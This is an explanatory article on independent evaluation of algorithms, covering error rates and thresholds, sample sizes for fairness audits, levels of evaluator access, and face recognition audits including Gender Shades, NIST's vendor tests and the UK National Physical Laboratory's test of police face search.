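# Independent external evaluation of algorithms: access, accuracy and unequal error rates

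## What an outside evaluation measures and what access it needs

Independent external evaluation, or third-party evaluation, is the testing of an algorithm by people who neither built it nor use it. Most of the algorithms covered here sort or score people. Police forces use them to match faces, courts to estimate who will reoffend, hospitals to identify patients whose condition may be worsening, and employers to rank applicants. Chatbots used by the general public are a newer case. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on people. They are often separate organisations with different information. An evaluation counts as an audit when the evaluator checks the system against a stated claim, a standard or a law.

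Evaluators mostly want to know how often a system is right, and whether it goes wrong more often for some groups than for others. Researchers call a difference in accuracy or error rates between groups "disparate performance". Accuracy and disparate performance are both hard to establish from outside, because the developer usually holds the system and its test results, while the deployer holds the records of what happened to people afterwards.

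### Error rates, thresholds and ground truth

In an invented example, a hospital runs a tool that scores every patient's risk of some illness, and staff examine anyone whose score is above a chosen value, called the threshold. Doctors later establish who was ill. The evaluator compares the tool's output with their diagnoses, which are the ground truth, meaning the best available record of the correct answer. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, including 100 who are ill.

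| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, and flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Ill, but missed | 20 | 40 |
| Healthy, but flagged | 45 | 90 |
| Healthy, and not flagged | 855 | 810 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 87% |

Across both groups the tool gives the right answer for 1,805 of 2,000 patients, an accuracy of 90.25%. A tool that flagged nobody would reach 90%, because nine patients in ten are healthy, so accuracy is a poor guide when true cases are rare. Two error rates are more informative. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of true cases that the tool fails to flag, which is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients that it wrongly flags, which is 5% in A and 10% in B. Both rates are twice as high in group B, a difference that can't be seen from the overall accuracy.

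Different people care about different ratios from the same counts. A doctor who sees an alert wants to know how often alerts are correct, which is 80 times in 125 for A (64%) and 60 times in 150 for B (40%). Every measure favours A in this example, but the measures often disagree. When true cases are more common in one group than in the other, no imperfect tool can equalise all three measures across the groups. This conflict became famous in the dispute over court risk scores.

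All these numbers apply to one threshold. If the hospital lowers it, the tool misses fewer ill patients but raises more false alarms. A hospital therefore can't learn much about the tool's error rates at one threshold from a developer's figures for another.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen true case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In group A, 100 ill and 900 healthy patients form 90,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. If the ill patient has the higher score in 76,500 of them, the AUC is 0.85. The AUC was the most common performance statistic among the validation studies in a 2022 review, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*. It is useful for comparing tools, but it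 depends only on the order of the scores, so two groups can have equal AUCs and very unequal miss rates. If everyone in group B scored ten points lower, the order within B and B's AUC would stay the same, but more of B's ill patients might fall below the hospital's threshold.

The ground truth can also be wrong. Court records show arrests and convictions, which are not the same as offences, and hospital records include only diagnosed illnesses. If doctors miss an illness more often in group B, the records list some of B's ill patients as healthy. When the tool correctly flags one of these patients, the evaluator counts a false positive.

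### How many cases a test takes

An evaluator sees a sample, and chance alone will produce some gap between two groups in a sample. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, adapt the standard formula for comparing two proportions to this problem. For false positive rates, with the same number of true negatives (people who are not true cases) from each group, it reduces to:

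n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of actual negatives in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The z values come from the normal distribution: 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a gap where none exists, and 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it has the assumed size. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

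For false positive rates of 5% and 10%, the required sample is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05², or about 430 true negatives per group. If the rates are ten times lower, at 0.5% and 1%, group B still has twice the error rate, but the evaluator needs 7.85 × (0.004975 + 0.0099) / 0.005², or about 4,700 per group. The numerator shrinks roughly tenfold but the denominator shrinks a hundredfold, so a more accurate system requires more data to show that its remaining errors fall unequally.

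Comparing miss rates requires testing more people, because only those who are ill count towards them. By the same formula, telling a 20% miss rate from a 40% one takes about 80 ill patients per group, and the invented hospital has 100. Telling 20% from 25% takes about 1,090 ill patients per group. With one patient in ten ill, that means testing about 10,900 people from each group. If the illness affected one in a hundred, it would mean testing about 109,000.

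An auditor may also tolerate a small gap between the groups. The tolerance is subtracted from the difference in the fraction's denominator, so allowing a gap of two percentage points raises the number needed from 430 to about 1,200. Singh and colleagues recommend drawing more people from the group whose results vary more, here group B, but in this example that only reduces the total from some 860 true negatives to about 840.

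Their test presumes the model fair until the data show otherwise. This suits an outside critic, who wants a finding of unfairness to withstand challenge. It also means that a small test with no significant gap is only weak evidence that the model is fair. They suggest that internal auditors might prefer to require evidence before calling a model fair. They add that earlier audits often gave no margin of uncertainty.

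### What an evaluator has to obtain

To measure error rates by group, an evaluator needs the version of the system in use, the deployer's threshold, and test cases that resemble the people the deployer uses it on. Each case needs a ground-truth answer and a label for the person's group. The evaluator must also be able to run every case through the system, which can be expensive if the developer charges per query, and be free to publish the results.

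The version tested matters because systems change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it, or as people use it differently. A hospital tool may change more slowly, but a test of last year's release can mislead in the same way.

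Singh and colleagues advise auditors choosing cases to first define the population that will face the model's decisions, such as the loan applicants in a lender's area. Auditors who cannot sample randomly from that population should state their results only for the people they did sample. If some kinds of people decline to take part, the estimate of the gap will be biased.

Outside evaluators also need freedom to publish, because an evaluation that stays with the developer cannot inform anyone else. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) mentions HireVue, a hiring software company that commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and controlled how it was released, which led to conflicted reporting of the findings. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), treats disclosure of an audit's scope and method as critical because nobody can compare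 audits without it.

### Why group labels are often missing

Many organisations have no record of which group a person belongs to, partly because of the law. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of that bank regulator's manual for examiners, lists exceptions, including monitoring required by a court or an enforcement agency and a lender's own "self-test". *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) explains that the restriction began as a guard against deliberate discrimination. A lender who does not know an applicant's race cannot easily act on it, but the missing information also prevents anyone from comparing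 error rates by race.

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, most of them technology companies. Almost all described the lack of demographic data as a significant barrier. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had data on age and gender, but few practitioners had direct access to data on race outside employment, healthcare and the occasional financial service. European data protection law partly explains this difference, since it gives extra protection to "special" categories of data, which include race but not age or gender. Few interviewees thought the law made collection impossible; their companies mostly preferred to avoid the risk. External consultants generally had very little sensitive data of any kind.

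An evaluator can ask people to volunteer demographic information, but volunteers may differ from everyone else, especially on questions about something like sexual orientation. The alternative is to infer the label from a proxy such as a name. The companies in the study by Andrus and colleagues rarely used such methods. One worry was that privacy law might require them to show people the inferred attributes. Random errors in the inferred labels also make gaps between groups look smaller. If a quarter of the labels in each of two equally sized groups are wrong at random, a true gap in miss rates of 40% against 20% appears as 35% against 25%.

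The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended its AI Act to widen the legal route for using sensitive data, such as racial origin, to detect and correct bias. The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Under the Act's *Article 4a*, developers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process such data for this purpose when no other data will do. Deployers of those systems, and developers and deployers of other systems, may do the same where the possible bias threatens health, safety or fundamental rights or could lead to unlawful discrimination, though the article does not require this wider group to test for bias. All of them must delete the data afterwards, and no other party may receive or access it. On a plain reading, this also bars independent evaluators from seeing the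 data.

### Levels of access

Evaluators also differ in how much of the system itself they can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes most of its categories of access from software testing and adds one for the material around a model. The parameters in the table are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's output.

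| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | Test sets, and attempts to provoke failures by hand or by automated trial |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probabilities behind an output | A search for failures that uses those values as a guide |
| White-box | All internal values, including the parameters, and the ability to train the model further | More efficient searches, study of internal mechanisms, further training to bring out hidden capabilities |
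| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, code, logs, internal test results, staff | Checks on data and method, and tests aimed at likely weak points |

Outside-the-box access can accompany any of the other three. A developer who fears theft can grant what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, which lets the evaluator run any analysis on the model but not copy its parameters.

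Black-box access to the hospital tool would be enough to measure its error rates if the evaluator also had the cases, the diagnoses and the labels. In their calculations, Singh and colleagues assume only the ability to query the model. When an evaluator of such a tool gets stuck, the missing information is often not in the model itself, such as which threshold the hospital chose.

Black-box testing has other limits. Nobody can try every input, so the evaluator finds only the failures that the chosen inputs provoke and misses rare ones. A model and the filter in front of it look like one system from outside, so it is hard to tell which of them failed. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Even an accurate measurement of a gap doesn't show its cause. The training data may contain too few people from group B, or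 the developer may have trained the tool to predict the wrong thing, and the remedies differ. Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access mostly on the basis of which techniques each level permits, and other researchers have since run experiments to measure how much that access helps.

### First-, second- and third-party evaluation

Auditors have long classified audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. Raji and colleagues describe three types. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract carries out the audit or hires someone to do it, as when a public body buys an AI product and has it assessed for bias. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent party carries out the audit, usually against existing standards. One example Raji and colleagues give is the US Food and Drug Administration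 examining a medical AI tool before it goes on sale.

Sources differ on how to classify a consultant hired by the company. The non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar, has been described as a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would class it as second-party, because it reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contractual tie to the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor hired by the company "external" and uses "third party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the company has not hired.

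In the broad sense, a third-party evaluator is anyone who neither built the system nor uses it. This definition usefully includes academics and journalists, who have uncovered many of the best-known failures and whose work, Raji and colleagues note, does not conventionally count as auditing. But it doesn't specify who chose the evaluator and who paid, and a press release that mentions a "third-party audit" may omit both.

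### What a developer's own figures can settle

A developer's own test results can be accurate and still mislead a buyer. Suppose the maker of the hospital tool had tested it on patients of whom nine in ten came from group A, with the illness equally common in both groups. The maker would have correctly reported a miss rate of 22%, but a hospital that mainly serves group B would see a rate close to 40%. Results can also mislead when a team checks each new version against the same test cases. The team will tend to keep changes that happen to suit those cases, so the score rises above what the tool can achieve for new patients. An outside tester can prevent this by using sequestered test data, which the developer never sees.

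An evaluator's incentives can also affect the results. The best numbers on this come from an older kind of tool, the scoring forms and structured checklists that clinicians and courts use to judge a person's risk of violence or reoffending. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) gathered 83 studies of nine such tools and compared their results by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who goes on to offend divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not. A tool no better than chance scores 1. The ratio averaged 6.22 in studies that had one of the tool's designers as an author and 3.08 in independent studies. A tool that wrongly flagged half of the non-offenders would catch about 86% of the offenders at the first ratio and 75% at the second. Tool designers or translators were authors on 25 of the studies, and none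 of the 25 disclosed that interest.

The comparison is limited because only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers' own studies, and those looked at violent offending alone more often than the independent ones did. Two earlier reviews had found no such effect, although designers of some of the tools wrote one and designers supervised the other. The gap may arise because designers apply their own tool with more skill, so it does not imply dishonesty. Whatever the explanation, a court that buys one of these tools will get the results of ordinary users.

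Sometimes there are no independent figures to compare. The 2022 sentencing review found only developers' own validation studies for two of the tools it covered, ORAS and OASys. A 2025 review, *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, describes a similar situation for the TRAP-18, a commercial tool. Its lead developer is an author of most of its validation studies and may receive royalties. The review does not allege misconduct, but it calls for independent replication.

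With language models, the more common problem is that developers report little or nothing. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) graded 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. Each was graded from 0 to 3 for the detail of its reporting on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and disparate performance. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. On disparate performance, OpenAI averaged 1.18 and Anthropic 0.67, where a 1 means a vague mention without details. Part of the overall gap probably comes from the method, because a developer scores 0 for leaving a subject out, whereas an outside paper on bias is included only because it studied bias. The grades also measure how much a report discloses, not how good the test was. Still, the researchers interviewed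 ten developers' representatives, who gave reasons that fit the pattern. One said that evaluations tend to run only if they help adoption or business metrics, "or if regulation forces us".

Internal tests can also go wrong even when someone at the company wants to run them. Brundage and colleagues describe teams that talk themselves out of doubts, and pressure on safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a release date. According to Raji and colleagues, Google dismissed researchers from its own AI team and blocked their critiques of large language models. They also observe that internal auditors tend to focus on what is easy to measure and on what worries customers and regulators. For example, a company that sells policing software has reason to listen to the police, who are its customers, more than to the people they stop. Perhaps for such reasons, outsiders do not regard internal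 audits as credible or independent, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025).

Internal testers can nonetheless do several things that outsiders cannot. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) argues that employees can examine the training data and intermediate versions of a model, which companies often guard as trade secrets, and can recommend changes to how the company builds its products early enough to make a difference. Only the developer can report some facts with authority, such as where the training data came from. The developer's or deployer's own staff also often have the best legal access to group labels, because the self-test exception in American credit law belongs to the lender and the European provision for sensitive data excludes other parties.

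Staff may also be more candid when nobody outside will read the result. Trade associations told NTIA that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their internal assessments. The agency largely accepted this, and agreed that internal evaluation was for now the more mature practice. It still judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, because organisations may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would.

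## Face recognition: from a researchers' test to a standing government programme

In spring 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ all sold software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. None of the companies documented their software's accuracy on any existing test set. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the three products independently and found that all of them were least accurate for darker-skinned women.

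These products performed gender classification, which labels a single face, whereas face recognition compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. A company can do well at one task and badly at the other, so the error rates from Gender Shades don't apply to the systems that police forces use. The study's method had more influence than its numbers. Two researchers used public photographs and ordinary customer access to test products that their makers had not reported on.

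### A balanced set of photographs

Existing test sets contained too few darker-skinned women to measure error rates for them reliably. In IJB-A, a US government set designed to be geographically diverse, only 22 of the 500 people (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and their websites offered portraits under permissive licences.

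The researchers inferred each politician's sex from name, title and appearance. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from lightest to darkest. The researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. These broad groups allowed for labels that were off by one type, an easy mistake to make from a photograph. The researchers then submitted the portraits to the companies' public interfaces and counted the errors.

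| Group | Share of portraits | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Comparing error rates by sex alone or skin type alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's product misclassified 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Across the three products, this group accounted for 61% to 72% of all errors.

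Photo quality was one possible explanation for the disparities, because the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits alone, which had comparable resolution and the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the true error rate for that group could still be as high as about 10%, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that size. The researchers concluded that image quality could not fully account for the disparities.

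"Gender Shades" could not establish the cause. It suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data, but none of the companies had described its training data. Microsoft and Face++ returned only "male" or "female", and IBM added a confidence score. The researchers could not change the thresholds, so no outsider could check whether different ones would have spread the errors more evenly.

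Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, so the audit was not wholly independent of one of the companies it covered. But anyone with the portraits could repeat the audit, which limits how much the affiliation matters.

### The retest

A second audit followed within two years. Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the 2018 products of the same three companies on the same portraits, and added Amazon and Kairos. The three original companies had released new versions with much lower error rates for the groups that had fared badly. Amazon and Kairos had high error rates, up to 31% for darker-skinned women.

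The retest does not prove that public naming made the difference, according to a commentary in Communications of the ACM. Amazon and Kairos had no earlier result to compare with, so they may have been improving too. The best evidence for an effect is a blog post Microsoft published in reply to the first audit, in which the company described changing its training data and testing practices so that its software would perform comparably across skin tones and genders.

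Another weakness of the retest was that it used the same 1,270 portraits, so it could not have detected whether a company had tuned its product to them. Buolamwini and Gebru had offered the portraits for download, so a company could have done this by 2018, though there is no evidence that any did.

### How NIST runs its tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards, avoids this problem by keeping its test photographs secret. It has tested face recognition for more than two decades. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, NIST's history of the programme, the 2006 round already used data withheld from developers. Early rounds were separate events, but developers can now enter whenever they are ready. NIST has since split the programme in two: the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers identity, and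 the other programme covers image analysis, such as estimating age or checking photo quality.

A developer writes its algorithm to fit a programming interface that NIST specifies, then submits it as a compiled library, a file that a computer can run but people can't easily read. NIST (2020) describes the entries as prototypes from the research laboratories of mostly commercial suppliers. NIST charges no fee, but it limits each participant to one submission every four months in the main tracks, according to the programme's web page, NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016).

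NIST then runs the software on government photographs, including police mugshots, visa-style application portraits and images from border crossings. It publishes the results with the developer's name and the submission date.

Gender Shades sent photographs to the companies' computers, whereas NIST runs the developers' software on photographs it holds itself. This protects the people in the photographs and keeps the test secret. The developers' code also stays secret, since NIST has only black-box access and its reports do not describe how the algorithms work. But NIST gets more from each query than Buolamwini and Gebru did, because the software returns a similarity score for each comparison. NIST can therefore choose the threshold itself and compare developers at the same overall rate of false matches. Comparing the scores directly would be meaningless, because some developers use a scale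 from 0 to 1 and others use one from 300 to 10,000.

### One-to-one and one-to-many search

NIST tests algorithms on two tasks. In the first, one-to-one comparison, software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. NIST measures false positives in this task by the false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. For this test, NIST pairs people of similar age, sex and ethnicity, because algorithms are most likely to confuse them.

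In one-to-many search, software compares one photograph with a whole database, called a gallery, as when police search a collection of mugshots. The corresponding measure, the false positive identification rate (FPIR), is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return at least one candidate at or above the threshold. NIST also reports misses for both tasks, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person.

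One-to-many search is harder because each search offers many chances of a false match. NIST (2022) gives a formula for algorithms that treat a search as a series of separate comparisons:

FPIRᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − FMRᵢⱼ)^nⱼ

Here, i is the group of the person in the search photograph, nⱼ is the number of people from group j in the gallery, and FMRᵢⱼ is the chance that a person from i falsely matches a person from j. The product is the chance that every comparison correctly stays below the threshold. If the false match rate is one in a million for everyone, a search of 10,000 people has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and a search of a million has a 63% chance.

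The formula also shows how the make-up of a gallery affects disparate performance. Suppose that two strangers from group X falsely match once in a million comparisons and two from group Y ten times in a million, while false matches across the groups are negligible. The same algorithm at the same threshold then gives these false positive identification rates:

| Gallery | Searches for people from X | Searches for people from Y | Y relative to X |
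|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 from X, 1,000 from Y | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.1 times |
| 5,000 from each | 0.5% | 4.9% | 10 times |
| 1,000 from X, 9,000 from Y | 0.1% | 8.6% | 86 times |

A police force whose mugshots are mostly of people from Y would therefore see a far larger gap than the one-to-one results suggest. Some one-to-many algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, so NIST has to measure their gap directly.

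Neither false positive measure fits every police use. Grother (2026), in slides on NIST's work, contrasts two policies for reviewing a search: staff look only at candidates above a threshold, or they look at up to eight candidates regardless of score. Under the second policy, reviewers see faces even when the person is not in the gallery, so preventing a false match depends entirely on the reviewer. For investigations that use this policy, NIST ranks algorithms by how often the right person is at the top of the list.

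### What NIST found about unequal errors

In December 2019 NIST published Interagency Report 8280, its study of demographic differences in face recognition. It covered nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers and used more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates often differed by less than a factor of 3. On the high-quality application portraits, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. Many algorithms, but not all, showed this kind of gap.

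NIST's web page *FRTE Demographics* attributes the two kinds of error to different causes. Misses depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an awkward angle. Better photography can fix much of this. False positives occur even with flawless portraits, when an algorithm gives pairs of strangers from one group systematically higher similarity scores than pairs from another. This can happen because the training data include too few faces from that group. Deployed systems usually apply one threshold to everyone, so the group with higher scores gets more false matches.

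Someone whom a face-based entry system fails to recognise has to try again or find another way in, but a false positive on a live watchlist can get a person thrown out of a shop or wrongly detained. The larger disparities are therefore in the error that can do more harm to an innocent person.

NIST now updates demographic tables alongside its accuracy rankings. In the March 2025 version of the one-to-one table, it set each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. It listed each algorithm's best and worst rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes, with the ratio between them. A buyer can therefore see whether an algorithm with a low average rate has a much higher rate for one group.

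The one-to-many results are harder to interpret. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (December 2025 version) describes a test that searches for visa-style portraits of about 654,000 people in a gallery of about 350,000 people photographed at border crossings. In one highlighted result, the false positive identification rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times the rate for Eastern European women. Elsewhere in the table, the multiple was no more than three.

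NIST warns that these figures apply only to this gallery, but its counts can be used to estimate the gallery's effect. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If nearly all false matches are with people from one's own group, East Asian women would have 3.4 times the Eastern European rate even with an algorithm that treated both groups equally. Dividing the published multiple of 200 by 3.4 gives an underlying false match rate about 60 times the Eastern European one. West African women had fewer chances of a false match, so the same correction raises their multiple from 19 to about 50. These estimates are rough, partly because the number of photographs per person varied, but they suggest that the two underlying gaps were similar in size, although the published multiples differ tenfold.

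The group labels are approximate too. NIST's records for this test include sex and country of birth but not ethnicity, so NIST uses country of birth as a proxy. To make the proxy reliable, it chose countries with little recent migration between continents, which ruled out France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The test therefore has no separate group for people such as Black Americans or British Asians, whose error rates buyers in those countries would want to know.

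### The programme in 2025 and 2026

NIST stopped testing twice in 2025. The first pause, from early August to 8 September, was for a computer upgrade, according to *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* in the trade publication Biometric Update. The second came with the federal government shutdown that autumn, when NIST processed no submissions and answered no inquiries, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*. Because NIST is publicly funded, it does not depend on the companies it tests, but a budget dispute in Congress can halt the testing.

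By March 2026 the programme had received more than 350 algorithms in the one-to-one track, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leaders had changed over the year but demographic disparities remained. In October NIST began requiring new participants in the one-to-many track to first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one comparison, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

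### Secret photographs and voluntary entries

Access to government photographs lets NIST test at a scale that few other testers could match. By the standard sample-size formula, distinguishing a false match rate of 3 in 100,000 from one of 6 in 100,000 takes about 785,000 comparisons per group. A large collection easily yields that many pairs, though pairs that share a photograph are not fully independent. Measuring misses requires at least two photographs of each person, so it could not have been done with a set of single portraits like the one in Gender Shades.

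With the photographs kept secret, a developer can still tune an algorithm to the test by using the published scores to choose between versions. The four-month limit makes this slow, and a developer learns much less from scores than from the photographs themselves.

Companies have a reason to take part because entry is free and they can advertise a good public ranking. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned supplier, announced that it had come first in most one-to-many scenarios, including a search of 12 million identities, and claimed a place in the "top tier in fairness" for false positives. Companies had no official ranking to support such a claim before NIST published results by group, and the claim still applies only to NIST's gallery.

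Accuracy has risen greatly while the programme has been running. The share of searches that failed to find a person who was in the database fell from 5% in 2010 to 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018, according to NIST. Patrick Grother, a NIST scientist, attributed the last drop to the industry's adoption of convolutional neural networks, a type of machine learning suited to images. It is hard to say how far NIST's tests hastened that change. Later algorithms do better still. In an example from Grother's 2026 slides, algorithms searched for a 2004 portrait of him among photographs of 12 million other people, and ranked it first even when the search photograph showed him in full profile.

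Because entry is voluntary, though, the rankings may not represent the market. In 2020 the head of Rank One, a face recognition company, complained that several prominent rivals had not entered the one-to-one test for three years or more, as Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics* reported. The new minimum for one-to-many entry will also keep out some weak algorithms, and a company can sell an algorithm without a NIST result.

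Companies that do enter choose which version to send. It may be a prototype that never goes on sale, and customers may be using a much older version. Commenting on the 2018 results, Grother said users would need to update their technology, which implies that many were running software well behind the versions NIST had tested.

Even when a customer uses the tested version, the test leaves out much of the deployed system. The deployer chooses the cameras, the threshold and the people in the gallery, and its staff decide what to do with a match. The demographic test searches with well-lit, front-facing portraits, so its miss rates are a poor guide to how often a system will miss people in stills from a shop's security camera. NIST cites the pharmacy chain Rite Aid as an example of what can go wrong. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, Rite Aid's face recognition system produced thousands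 of false matches. A test at the deployer's settings can cover some of what is missing, and the United Kingdom has had one for police face search.

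## Police face search in the United Kingdom: a test at the settings in use

When British police have a picture of a suspect but no name, they can search for the face in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. The search picture usually comes from a security camera, a phone or social media. A trained operator looks through the faces the software returns and passes any likely match to an investigating officer. Police call this retrospective facial recognition, as opposed to live facial recognition, which scans passers-by.

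The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, buys the face search software for all police forces, which have used an algorithm from the company Cognitec since 2021. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test described here. The Home Office's own tests in 2022 showed that the new software returned seven times as many correct matches as the old, but with more false positives for women than for men and results that varied between racial groups, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In winter 2023, the Home Office commissioned an independent test from the UK's national measurement institute.

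### A test with 401 volunteers

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, the version police were using, whereas in NIST's programme developers choose which version is tested. Like NIST, NPL received a similarity score with each candidate, so it could calculate the error rates at any threshold.

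The Metropolitan Police had collected the test photographs in 2022 for National Physical Laboratory (2023), a Home Office-funded study of a rival algorithm from NEC. The 401 volunteers were actors and extras from agencies, plus some police cadets under 18. They posed for custody-style portraits and less formal pictures, including selfies. They also stated their own ethnicity, so NPL did not need a proxy such as country of birth. For the gallery, NPL mixed one portrait of each volunteer with about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men).

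NPL ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers whose portrait it had left out. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns a list of strangers whenever the person is absent. The table shows how often it found the right person at each threshold, and the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches for absent people that returned anyone.

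| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | Asian | Black | White | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

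Lowering the threshold brings smaller and smaller gains. Going from 0.80 to 0.75 finds the right person in another 0.5% of searches but raises the false positive rate from 2.7% to 13.1%.

The threshold also affects how large the disparity looks. At 0.80, the rate for Black people is about 140 times the rate for white people. At 0.70, it is only about four times as high, but the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 39. The lower threshold produces far more false matches for every group, yet it would seem fairer if judged by the ratio alone.

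A high threshold removes the false matches, but the software still misses some groups more often than others. At a threshold of 0.90, it missed 17% of the Black men it should have found and 1% of the Asian men. A miss does little harm to the person in the search picture and mainly hinders the investigation.

The difference between Black and white volunteers is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 140-fold ratio is much less certain. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, which suggests that one volunteer accounts for nearly all of it, and one more false match could have halved the ratio. The test included 60 Black women, whose true rate at this threshold probably lies between 5% and 15%.

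### From the test gallery to the real database

The real database is about a hundred times the size of the test gallery and far less balanced. NPL cites arrest figures in which about 1% of the people arrested were Black women and 13% were white women. If the database has roughly that mix, its 19 million photographs include about 190,000 of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and 2.5 million of white women, 84 times as many. If each comparison in a search is independent and false matches occur only within a group, the false positive rate at a setting of 0.80 would rise from 9.9% to about 49% for Black women and from 0.1% to about 8% for white women. The rate for Black women would then be about 6 times the rate for white women, down from about 100 times, but the gap would widen from 10 percentage points to about 40. These are rough estimates, and blurred search pictures would change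 them.

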